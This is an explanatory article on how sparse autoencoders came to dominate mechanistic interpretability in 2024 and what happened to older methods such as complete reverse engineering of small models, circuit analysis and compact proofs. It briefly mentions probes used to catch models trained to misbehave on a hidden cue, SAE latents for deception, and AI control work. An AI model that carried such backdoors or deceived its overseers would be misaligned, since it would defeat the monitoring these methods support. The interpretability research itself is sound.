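# Interpretability methods that lost attention to sparse autoencoders in 2024, and what became of them

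## What sparse autoencoders are and why researchers turned to them

Mechanistic interpretability researchers study how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs by trying to work out what its internal parts do. From late 2023 to early 2025, they put much of their effort into one tool, the sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a small second network that rewrites a language model's internal state as a sum of a few parts, each of which, ideally, a person can recognise and name. The field already had other tools. Some groups reverse-engineered tiny models completely or described larger ones neuron by neuron. Others trained simple classifiers on a model's internal states, or shifted those states in a chosen direction to change what the model wrote. SAEs drew researchers away from this work because they offered a way around an obstacle that had stalled the most ambitious projects.

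### Activations, neurons and circuits

A transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector of numbers, hundreds long in the smallest models and thousands long in large ones. That vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention module, which moves information between positions in the text, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position alone. Neither module replaces the vector; each adds its own output to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe the state after n layers as a plain sum:

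h = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (aₙ + mₙ)

Here h₀ is the token's initial vector, and a and m are the outputs of each layer's attention module and MLP. This running total is called the residual stream. Any vector the model computes, in the residual stream or inside a module, is called an activation.

An MLP multiplies its input by a matrix to get a larger number of coordinates, applies a simple function to each coordinate separately, and multiplies by a second matrix to bring the result back to the size of the residual stream. The function is often ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The coordinates at the middle stage are the neurons. Because the function acts on each neuron separately, it is reasonable to hope that each one stands for one thing. Nothing in the residual stream singles out its coordinates this way, so a meaningful direction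 there could point anywhere.

Some neurons in image models respond to curves and little else, but *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) observes that neurons this specific seem to be rare in large language models. Most are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

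This is a particular problem for researchers looking for circuits, which are small sets of a model's parts, with the connections between them, that account for a particular behaviour. Researchers test a proposed circuit by interfering with it. In an ablation, they remove one part's contribution, for example by setting it to zero or to its average, and see how the output changes. In activation patching, they copy activations from one run of the model into another. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used a sentence in which Alice and Bob go to a store and Alice gives a snack to someone, which the model should complete with "Bob". They ran the model on a second version with "Vanessa" in Bob's place, saved its internal state, and copied pieces of that state into the run on the original sentence. The closer this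 brought the predictions to those of the Vanessa run, the more the copied pieces had to do with the name. Such experiments are hard to interpret when the part being tested is a neuron that handles both Korean text and HTTP requests, because an ablation removes its contribution to both.

### Superposition

The best-known explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in Korean".

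Suppose a network must represent three features in two dimensions. If the features are equally important and equally rare, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle, with the features along the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). When only the first feature is present, the activation is (1, 0). To read the features back, the network takes the dot product of the activation with each direction, which gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU then turns the two negative numbers into zero, so the result is exactly right. When the first two features are present, the activation is (0.5, 0.87) and the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so each of the two shows up at half its strength. When all three are present, they cancel and the activation is zero.

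The scheme is therefore worthwhile only if features are rare. If each occurs independently on one input in a hundred, only about one in a hundred of the inputs that contain any feature will contain more than one, so the network loses little by storing the third feature. However, the first coordinate now changes with all three features, so anyone who studies it alone will find it polysemantic.

Networks learn such arrangements through ordinary training. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were common, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When the features were equally important and each was present 5% of the time, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon. Without the ReLU, superposition never helped. Real models have far more dimensions, which leaves room for a vast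 number of directions that are almost at right angles to each other.

It is less certain how well this describes large language models. Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis and point out that neurons can be polysemantic without it. Bricken and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, saw this when they first tried to train models that had no superposition. The models' neurons were still polysemantic, even when only one could fire at a time.

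They explained why with a small calculation. Suppose a model has a single on-off neuron, and four equally likely contexts A, B, C and D each call for a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model can predict A's token with certainty but must split its probability evenly among three tokens in the other contexts, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.7. Training on text prediction therefore favors the neuron that fires for two contexts. The team instead left the model as it was and looked for the feature directions afterwards, an option that Elhage and colleagues had also listed.

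### How a sparse autoencoder works

Finding features in a trained model is a case of dictionary learning, which neuroscientists and engineers had studied since the 1990s. Given a large collection of vectors, dictionary learning finds a long list of directions such that each vector is roughly a sum of a few of them. Bricken and colleagues tried several classic algorithms before settling on the SAE, a cruder approximation that could handle billions of activations. They also worried that a stronger algorithm might find features that the model itself could not access, whereas an SAE has much the same structure as an MLP layer and should be about as powerful.

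An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. In slightly simplified notation, this is the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. For an activation x, the encoder computes a value for every entry i in the dictionary:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

The vector eᵢ is a learned direction and bᵢ a learned offset. When the offset is negative it acts as a threshold, and the value stays at zero unless x points far enough along eᵢ. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from these values:

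x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here dᵢ is the direction that entry i contributes to the sum, and c is a constant vector. Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss small, on average over a great many activations:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its rebuilt version. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds up the sizes of all the contributions, so every non-zero entry increases the loss. λ sets the strength of this penalty. The penalty includes ‖dᵢ‖, the length of the decoder direction, because training could otherwise lower it by shrinking all the values and lengthening all the directions to match, which would leave the sum unchanged. Penalising the number of non-zero values would be more natural, but that number changes in jumps and so provides no useful gradient for training.

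The entries of the dictionary are the SAE's latents. Many papers call them features, but a latent is only a candidate feature. Training ensures that it helps to rebuild activations, but doesn't guarantee that the model uses it or that it means anything. There are usually many more latents than dimensions in the activation, but few are non-zero at once. The largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 34 million latents, of which fewer than 300 were non-zero on an average token.

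Researchers work out what a latent means only after training, usually by reading the passages on which its value is highest. To do this for many latents, Cunningham and colleagues used an automated procedure from OpenAI. One language model writes a description of the latent from sample passages, and another uses the description to predict the latent's values on other passages. The latent's interpretability score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values.

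The rebuilt activation never exactly matches the original. The difference, x − x̂, is the reconstruction error, and it can contain a lot of information that the latents miss. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced one layer's activations in Pythia-70M, a small open model, with the rebuilt ones, the model's perplexity (roughly, the number of tokens it is choosing between at each step) rose from 25 to 40. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, did the same with OpenAI's GPT-4 and their largest SAE. The model then predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same SAE scored 98.2% on an older metric, which compares the damage with that of setting the activation to zero, but zeroing the residual stream damages a model so badly that almost any replacement scores well.

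The latents an SAE learns also depend on the size of its dictionary. In feature splitting, one latent in a small dictionary often becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. In feature absorption, a general latent fails to fire on some cases because a more specific latent fires instead. For example, a latent for cities might stay at zero on "Paris" because the dictionary also has a latent for Paris. A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it predicts an MLP's output from its input, so it approximates the layer's computation rather than reconstructing a single activation.

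### From small models to GPT-4

In nine months, researchers went from training SAEs on very small language models to training them on some of the largest. Cunningham and colleagues, who built on an interim report by Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, published in September 2023. Their SAE latents had higher interpretability scores than single coordinates of the residual stream, random directions, or components from two standard statistical methods. The advantage shrank in later layers and had almost disappeared by the last one. Scores also varied between latents, ranging from −0.11 to 0.57 among the first five in one dictionary. But a training run took under an hour on a single GPU and needed no labels.

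A large part of the appeal of SAEs was that they need no labels. A probe, a classifier trained on labelled examples to read a property off activations, can find only what somebody thought to label, whereas an SAE can find things nobody was looking for. *Towards Monosemanticity*, which followed in October 2023, gives an example from a one-layer model with 512 neurons. An SAE with 512 latents had one for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. An SAE with 4,096 latents had three. One responded more strongly to letters and another to digits. The third followed no obvious rule until the team noticed that it responded to base64 strings that encode readable text.

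Bricken and colleagues also checked whether such latents reflected the model or only the text. When they trained an SAE on a copy of the model with shuffled weights, they could make little sense of its latents, except those for single tokens. They also compared two models that differed only in their random starting points, and found that the typical latent from one had a counterpart in the other with a correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. This is decent evidence that SAEs pick up something real about the models, though latents may not be the units in which the models compute.

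The evidence also came from a toy model, and the main doubt at the time was whether SAEs would work on a model that people used. Templeton and colleagues addressed this in May 2024 by training three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. The training loss fell predictably as they used more compute, and some latents represented famous people, security holes in code, and deception. But at this scale the SAEs left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained, and about 65% of the latents in the largest SAE were dead, meaning they never fired on a sample of ten million tokens.

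*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026 reissue) gives a full account of one of the more careful tests, which examined a latent for errors in code. The latent fired on a misspelt variable name in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in English prose. It also fired on division by zero. When the researchers set its value high on correct code, the model produced a false error message. When they set it to a negative value on faulty code, the model gave the output that the code would have produced without the bug.

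A latent for the Golden Gate Bridge made the method famous. It responded to the bridge in several languages and in pictures, although the SAE had been trained only on text. When Anthropic held the latent's value at ten times its normal maximum, Claude described itself as the bridge. The same week, Anthropic let the public talk to the altered model for 24 hours. According to the announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*, the model would recommend spending $10 on driving across the bridge and paying the toll, and if asked for a love story, it would tell of a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

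The well-known demonstration established only that one direction had a strong and intelligible effect on one model. The researchers had chosen to showcase latents that were easy to interpret, and they had no rigorous measure of how reliably a latent fires when its concept is present. It was also possible to steer a model with a direction found without an SAE, and simpler methods of finding directions often outperformed SAEs in later comparisons.

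In June 2024 Gao and colleagues reported an SAE with 16 million latents for GPT-4. They replaced the sparsity penalty with a rule called TopK, which keeps the k largest values for each activation and sets the rest to zero. TopK directly controls how many latents are in use and avoids a side effect of the penalty, which shrinks every value, even those of latents that should be strong. Together with other changes to training, it left only 7% of the latents dead. Larger dictionaries generally did better on their measures of quality, which gave reason to think that more compute would continue to produce better latents.

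Researchers were interested in scale because they hoped a good dictionary would supply the units for studying any question about a model, whereas each probe or hand-found circuit could be used to answer only one. With such a dictionary, they could watch the latents, trace circuits through them, or alter them. Elhage and colleagues had argued in 2022 that a complete list of a model's features would be a powerful tool for safety, because researchers could then make claims about the whole model, such as that no feature related to deception takes part in a certain kind of circuit. Such a guarantee requires a complete list, and the reconstruction errors showed that the SAEs did not provide one. Many researchers treated this as a problem that better training could solve. Later in 2024 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a large collection of trained SAEs for its open Gemma 2 models, which let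 people without the means to train their own start work immediately.

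## How far research concentrated on sparse autoencoders in 2024

Gemma Scope was an expensive project for an interpretability team, and is one of several signs that the leading laboratories had settled on SAEs by 2024. How far everyone else followed is harder to establish. Nobody seems to have counted interpretability papers by method, so the evidence is mostly what researchers wrote about their own and each other's plans, and rough estimates of how many people worked on each method.

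### What the laboratories were doing

In April 2024 the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind wrote that its two main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and to do more basic science on them. Six of the seven short pieces in its update were about SAEs, and the seventh described software for reading and changing activations. The team tested a way of reducing the number of dead latents, tried replacing the encoder with an algorithm that works out the latents' values afresh for each input, and trained SAEs on toy models in the hope of finding a faster test bed. It also used SAEs to study steering vectors, the directions that researchers add to activations to change what a model writes. The team broke down steering vectors from a 2023 paper by Turner and colleagues into latents, and could sometimes build better ones out of the latents.

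Anthropic's effort was less lopsided. Its *Circuits Updates* (2024) for the same month names three main interpretability teams, for dictionary learning, attention and circuits, and announces a small group to look for model architectures that are easier to interpret. Apart from job openings and comments on other people's papers, four of the issue's seven items are about SAEs. In another item, an essay, Tom Henighan compares superposition to caloric, a fluid that physicists once believed carried heat. Caloric does not exist, but Sadi Carnot used it in an analysis of steam engines that still holds. Henighan argued that superposition could likewise be useful even if it was later disproved, so at least some of the team knew they were relying on an idea that might be wrong. By June, Anthropic was discussing several recent papers that proposed other ways of training SAEs.

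In April 2024 Anthropic estimated that there were perhaps 50 full-time positions in mechanistic interpretability worldwide, and its own team had 17 people. The estimate probably leaves out many students and academics who did similar work under other names. But if it is roughly right, Anthropic employed about a third of the full-time researchers, and two or three employers could change what a large part of the field worked on.

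According to its paper, Gemma Scope used over 20% of the compute that had gone into training OpenAI's GPT-3, and the team saved about 20 pebibytes (some 20 million gigabytes) of activations to disk. Christopher Potts, a linguist and computer scientist at Stanford, estimates that 20% of GPT-3's training compute would cost between $210,000 and $350,000 at cloud prices. Training GPT-3 took 3.14 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, and 20% of that is about 6.3 × 10²². One of Google's AI chips, running at half its peak speed, performs about 10¹⁴ operations a second, so the job would take 175,000 chip-hours at $1.20 to $2.00 an hour. The estimate leaves out the cost of running the Gemma models to produce the activations and of storing them. It may also be too low for the training itself, because Potts assumed 16-bit arithmetic and believes that Gemma Scope used 32-bit, which is slower.

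This is a small sum for Google, but few university groups could spend it on one set of SAEs. Potts points out that training thousands of tiny supervised models can cost less than training one large SAE. But Google released its SAEs for free, which made them the easy choice for people who could not have paid to train their own.

### When the concentration began and ended

Potts also gives the most definite dates. He says people equated all of interpretability with SAEs from about 23 May 2024 to 26 March 2025. The period began with the release of Golden Gate Claude, when he thinks the field committed fully to SAEs. At the end of the period, Google DeepMind published negative results on SAEs and gave them a lower priority, and Anthropic seemed to Potts to be moving on to transcoders and crosscoders. (A crosscoder is a relative of the SAE with one dictionary shared across several layers or models.)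 Potts recalls meeting junior researchers during these ten months who could not imagine doing interpretability any other way.

The end date fits other evidence. *White-box Methods for AI Control*, dated 27 March 2025, already refers to waning enthusiasm for SAEs in its summary of a conversation with Neel Nanda (2025), who leads the DeepMind team and so was in a good position to know. The start date needs qualifying, since DeepMind had announced its two goals a month before Golden Gate Claude and Anthropic had been scaling up SAEs since the previous autumn. May 2024 is better understood as when researchers elsewhere followed.

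Potts gave these dates in 2026, and he has a stake in the matter. He helped develop a competing method, which uses labelled examples to locate the variables that a model computes with, and a benchmark on which SAEs did badly. But he had also objected at the time, writing on Twitter on 5 August 2024 that the rapid convergence on SAEs seemed premature because they had no record of empirical success that would justify excluding the other options. He would have preferred the field to pursue a range of methods.

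Nanda, a leading supporter of SAEs, described the evidence in much the same way. His view had appeared ten days earlier in *How the AI safety technical landscape has changed in the last year* (tlevin, 2024), which published answers from researchers at Constellation, a shared workspace in the San Francisco Bay Area. He said that SAEs had become a very big deal and that many of the top teams were focused on them. He found them very promising, but said they had yet to show conclusively that they could beat simpler methods in a fair comparison on a real task. He and Potts therefore agreed that SAEs were unproven, but differed over how much of the field's effort they should get. That December, in the abstract of a talk on the evidence for SAEs at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, Nanda (2024) still called them a big focus of recent work.

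### Counts of papers and people

These are the impressions of people close to the subject, and the available counts are not quite enough to test them. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 into nine approaches, which are too broad to separate SAEs from other interpretability methods.

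Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, surveyed SAEs and little else, so their figures can't show what share of interpretability research SAEs ever had. Their yearly figures add up to 1 study for 2023, 18 for 2024, 53 for 2025 and 66 for 2026 up to mid-October. They warn against reading this as a growth curve, because it covers only the 138 studies they selected and counts a 2024 preprint under 2025 if a conference published it that year. Some of the studies under 2025 may therefore come from the 2024 boom. Still, the figures make it hard to believe that SAE research collapsed when the enthusiasm faded.

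Two editions of a yearly catalogue come closest to comparing the methods. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), published at the end of December, estimates how many full-time staff worked on each research agenda. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) does the same a year later and lists more of the resulting papers and posts.

| Line of work | Staff, 2024 | Staff, 2025 | Works listed, 2025 |
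|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders and relatives | 10–50 | 50–100 | 44 |
| General mechanistic interpretability (2025: reverse engineering) | 100+ | 100–200 | 33 |
| Concept-based interpretability (2025: monitoring concepts) | 10–100 | 50–100 | 11 |
| Activation engineering, including steering vectors | "10+?" | 20–100 | 15 |
| Causal abstraction (labelled interventions) | 1–10 | 10–30 | 3 |
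| Model diffing (comparing versions of a model) | no separate entry | 10–30 | 9 |

The review is shallow, as its title says, because the compilers spent about an hour on each entry in 2024 and about two hours in 2025. The ranges are wide, the categories overlap and changed between editions, and the compilers acknowledge that the first edition is likely to miss academic work, so percentages calculated from the staff columns would be unreliable.

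In the 2024 column, though, the range for concept-based interpretability, which looks for high-level concepts in a model instead of building up from its smallest parts, starts at the same number as the range for SAEs and goes twice as high, so the column doesn't show nearly everyone working on SAEs. The true number for SAEs was probably larger than their row shows, because other entries also include SAE work. The general entry lists dictionary learning among its outputs, and the concept-based entry includes a paper on the geometry of SAE latents.

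The last column is a better measure of output, though it covers a year when opinion had already turned against SAEs. Arb Research lists 44 works under SAEs, more than under any other interpretability agenda. Its lists for all the interpretability agendas total about 200 works, counting some more than once, so SAEs account for a little over a fifth. Some of the 44 criticize the method, including a paper arguing that SAEs do not find canonical units of analysis. SAEs therefore received a great deal of attention, from critics as well as supporters, but most of the published work was on other topics.

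### What carried on

Work on other methods continued in 2024. The 2024 *Shallow review* lists 17 outputs under SAEs and 12 under activation engineering. The latter include work on steering Meta's Llama 2 and on a single direction that controls whether a model refuses a request. Transluce, a new non-profit laboratory with a staff of about six, was producing automatic descriptions of neurons. Causal abstraction, which Potts favours, had at most ten full-time researchers by the same estimate, but had $737,000 in publicly announced funding over two years.

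Academic meetings were fairly open to such work. The first academic workshop on mechanistic interpretability took place in July 2024 at ICML, another large machine learning conference. Its organisers, in *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024* (2024), invited any work that furthered a principled understanding of a model's internals, even if it was not "traditional" mechanistic interpretability. That summer's programme for the New England Mechanistic Interpretability workshop (2024) opened with a morning of talks on subjects such as software for accessing a model's internals and the way chatbots drift from their instructions, and none of the talk titles mentioned SAEs. An invitation and half a day's programme are thin evidence, but they suggest that the community was open to more than one method.

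A method can lose its share of a field's attention even as more people work on it. If ten out of fifty researchers work on a method one year and fifteen out of 150 do the next, its share has halved, from 20% to 10%, but the number of people working on it has grown by half. Interpretability was growing quickly at the time. Anthropic had hired ten people for its interpretability team in 2023 and expected to keep hiring into 2025. The most likely outcome for most of the older methods is therefore a smaller share of a larger field, and a claim that work on one of them actually shrank needs separate evidence.

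It also matters who lost interest, because a few companies hold the most capable models and outsiders cannot read the activations of a model whose weights are private. A method that only universities pursue may advance well on small open models while nobody learns whether it works on the largest ones. A probe takes very little compute to train, so a university group with an open model and some labelled data can make real progress. A method that needs as much compute as Gemma Scope would be held back far more if the companies ignored it. Interest could also differ within a company. In the same spring that Anthropic's interpretability team was scaling up SAEs, other researchers there used simple probes to catch models that they had trained to misbehave on a hidden cue.

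Some older lines of research continued by adopting SAEs, most clearly the search for circuits. In early 2024, Marks, Rager and colleagues traced circuits in a small Pythia model using SAE latents as the components, and kept the reconstruction errors as extra components so that nothing was left out. Anthropic highlighted the paper among work by other groups. Because the paper belongs equally to research on SAEs and on circuits, a count by method could list it under either or both, and that choice would affect how neglected circuits appear to have been.

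Each method therefore needs its own verdict, based on two questions. The first is whether researchers really neglected it, which depends on whether the number of people working on it fell or only their share of the field, and whether the decline was general or limited to a few laboratories. The second is whether researchers returned to it. New papers are weak evidence of a return if academics never dropped the method. Stronger evidence would be that the laboratories that had turned to SAEs took it up again, or that somebody used it for a job that SAEs had failed to do.

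## Reverse engineering small models completely

Complete reverse engineering is the strictest of the older programmes. Researchers try to account for everything a network does from input to output, so they choose networks small enough for one person to look at every part. They usually train them on tasks people already know how to solve, such as arithmetic, which makes it easier to recognise an algorithm in the weights. A good account should allow them to replace parts of the network with formulas and get the same outputs.

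### Addition on a circle

The best-known success came before the turn to SAEs. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113 (divide the sum by 113 and keep the remainder), using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon memorised those pairs and did badly on the rest, but after about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to almost 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

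The network had learned to place the numbers around a circle. Its first matrix turns a number a into two coordinates:

cos(2πka/p) and sin(2πka/p)

Here p is the modulus and k is a whole number called the frequency. As a increases, each coordinate rises and falls like a wave, and the point they describe travels around the circle k times before a reaches p. Attention and the MLP then combine the waves for a and b using two identities from school trigonometry:

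cos(2πk(a+b)/p) = cos(2πka/p) cos(2πkb/p) − sin(2πka/p) sin(2πkb/p)

sin(2πk(a+b)/p) = sin(2πka/p) cos(2πkb/p) + cos(2πka/p) sin(2πkb/p)

This gives the point for a + b. If the sum is larger than p, the point has simply gone past its starting place, so the circle takes care of the remainder. The final matrices compare this point with the point for each possible answer c, and give c the score

cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p)

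The score reaches its maximum of 1 when a + b − c is a multiple of p, which is true only of the right answer.

Take p = 7, a = 5 and b = 4. With k = 1, the number 5 sits at (−0.22, −0.97) and 4 sits at (−0.90, −0.43). The identities combine them into (−0.22, 0.97), which is the point for 2, and 9 does leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 7. The scores for all seven answers, with two different frequencies, are:

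| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Score, k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

Either frequency alone picks out c = 2, but their sum does so by a much wider margin, because the wrong answers that score well on one frequency score badly on the other. The wider margin matters more when p is large. With p = 113 and a single frequency, the best wrong answer scores 0.998. The trained network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

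Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing parts of the network's output. Removing any one of the five frequencies made the loss much higher, while removing everything except the five cut the loss by 70%, so the rest of the output was slightly harmful. The account is still incomplete, because the formula explains 95% of the variance in the scores and 79 of the 512 neurons do not closely fit a single frequency.

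Knowing the algorithm also let the researchers watch it form. They removed the five frequencies and measured how badly the network then did on its training data. This loss began to climb after about 1,400 passes, which meant the network was already relying on the circle. Its answers on unseen pairs did not reveal this until about 9,400 passes, when they suddenly improved as the network shed what it had memorised.

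### The same task with a different algorithm

This is only one of the ways a transformer can learn to add. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks to add modulo 59. The trigonometric identities require multiplying a's waves by b's, which attention makes possible. When the team fixed the attention to weight every position equally, the network still arranged the numbers in circles and learned the task, but it used a different algorithm.

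This algorithm works with the midpoint between the two numbers' points. In the example above, the midpoint of 5 and 4 is (−0.56, −0.70). All pairs with the same remainder have their midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle, so the network only has to work out which line it is on. Zhong and colleagues named this method the Pizza, because the regions around the lines look like slices, and named the earlier one the Clock. The Pizza's score for an answer c is

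|cos(πk(a−b)/p)| · cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p)

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It is 0.90 for 5 and 4, but 0.22 for 6 and 3, which also add up to 9 but lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle. The Pizza therefore produces much less confident scores for 6 + 3 than for 5 + 4, whereas the Clock produces the same scores for both. When the team reduced the network with fixed attention to a single circle, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its scores and the Clock formula about 75%. Accuracy was 33% with one circle and 91% with three, since pairs that are opposite on one circle are usually closer together on another.

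Both algorithms can answer every question correctly, so accuracy doesn't show which one a network has learned. That depends on the network's width and how much it can use attention. Even on this task, the field's favourite, the two algorithms explained only a minority of the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained. Of the one-layer transformers, 34% arranged the numbers in circles, and the share fell to between 6% and 12% for those with two to four layers. The others used lines or three-dimensional curves, which the team left for later study.

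*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) looked for a single abstract description of the different solutions that networks learn for modular addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) studied modular multiplication, which earlier analyses had judged harder to interpret because they found a messy mixture of all frequencies. The mixture appeared because those analyses used waves over the numbers in their usual order, while the network works with exponents. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, with 5 = 3⁵ and 4 = 3⁴. To multiply 5 by 4, one can add the exponents to get 9, then subtract 6 because the powers repeat every six steps. The result is 3³ = 27, which leaves a remainder of 6, as 20 does. The network also adds exponents on a circle, and its pattern looks tidy when the numbers are ordered by exponent.

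### A circuit in GPT-2 small

Researchers also tried to explain one behaviour in a model that had learned from ordinary text. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), the classic attempt, studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, completes sentences like the one about Alice and Bob that Cunningham and colleagues later used. One example is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". The model gives the right name a higher probability than the other name in 99.3% of such sentences. The task is called indirect object identification, and a simple rule solves it: find the names, discard the one that appears twice, and write the other.

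The team proposed that a circuit of 26 attention heads, out of the 144 in GPT-2 small, produces this behaviour. An attention module consists of several heads, each of which attends to certain tokens and copies information from them. The 26 heads fall into seven groups. Some detect at the second "John" that the name has already occurred. Others carry that information to the end of the sentence, where it makes a third group, the name movers, attend less to "John". The name movers attend to "Mary" instead and copy it to the output. The team found these heads by working backwards from the output. They swapped in activations from sentences with three unrelated names and let each swap take effect only along a chosen path.

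To test the circuit, they replaced the activity of all the other heads with averages. With only the 26 heads intact, the gap between the two names' scores was 87% as large as in the full model. When they then disabled all the name movers, the gap surprisingly shrank by only 5%, because eight other heads, normally less important, had taken over the job. Ablation can therefore understate how much a part matters, because removing it changes what the rest of the model does.

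The circuit includes these backup heads, but it is still incomplete. In a targeted search, the team found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model differently, by up to 87% of the original gap. They also left all the MLPs running and did not explain them, although the model cannot do the task when every MLP after the first is disabled. The team did use their explanation to predict errors. If the circuit detects repeated names, mentioning Mary again in an extra sentence should make the model more likely to choose the wrong name. With such sentences added, the model ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. But Wang and colleagues admitted that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

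Two years later, in December 2024, Daniel Tan called it the most interesting circuit anyone had found in a language model, and considered this damning for the field (Tan, 2024, *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability*). He had spent part of that year trying to build circuits from SAE latents and transcoders, and had concluded that existing SAEs might not be good enough. This is one researcher's judgement, but it supports the idea that SAEs had taken up effort that might have gone into finding circuits made of a model's own parts, and had not yet produced better circuits.

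### Explanations as proofs

Some researchers kept working on very small models in 2024, at the height of the enthusiasm for SAEs. The most ambitious work, *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), proposed grading an explanation objectively by how much it helps prove that a network performs well.

"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies 151 small transformers, each with one layer, one attention head and no MLP, trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so if 50 and 49 are both present, 50 gets about 3.4 times as much as 49.

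Anyone can prove how accurate such a network is by running it on all 16.8 million possible sequences, which requires no understanding at all. An explanation ought to provide a shortcut. For example, if position in the sequence hardly matters, the proof need not check every ordering separately. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies that used their explanation to different degrees. These three show the trade-off, with accuracies averaged over the 151 networks:

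| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Treat attention, copying and the direct path from input to output separately | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof is impressive because it needs about four million times less computation than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points weaker. The third is more worrying because it relies on the most understanding of the model but gives a much weaker guarantee.

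The trouble comes from approximation error, the small remainder left when an explanation describes only what each part of the network mostly does. In an ordinary ablation, the researcher replaces that remainder with an average, but in a proof, the researcher has to assume the most harmful possible value for every part at once. The sum of a hundred independent errors, each either +1 or −1, is typically about 10 in size, but the worst case is 100. When the errors pass through several matrices in a row, the worst cases multiply.

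The part of the network that determines where it attends is very simple as a whole, with one pattern about 620 times stronger than the next. But when the team simplified each of its component matrices separately and assumed the worst combination of errors, their limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspected that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't accumulate, which would be a serious obstacle in a model with dozens of layers. As one possible solution, they suggested estimating what typically happens instead of the worst case.

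Other groups took the method further. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which compares ways of judging interpretability research, lists two later papers that use the method and recommends it as a test of whether an explanation is both accurate and simple. This line of work therefore continued, though it remained small.

### Networks with 10, 32 and 432 parameters

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, had funded the work on compact proofs. In January 2026 it released a collection of tiny trained networks as a challenge to the rest of the field. ARC's *AlgZoo* argues that researchers who hope to understand models completely have put too little effort into fully understanding slightly complex models, compared with partly understanding enormously complex ones. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, and ARC believes it more or less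 fully understands those with up to 32.

The work on modular addition succeeded with a transformer of more than 200,000 parameters, but it had a different standard for an explanation. Nanda and colleagues could check their formulas by running the network on every possible input. ARC wants an explanation that makes it possible to calculate a network's accuracy from its weights, without running it on examples. It calls the result a mechanistic estimate. Unlike a proof, such an estimate can be made without assuming the worst about whatever it leaves out.

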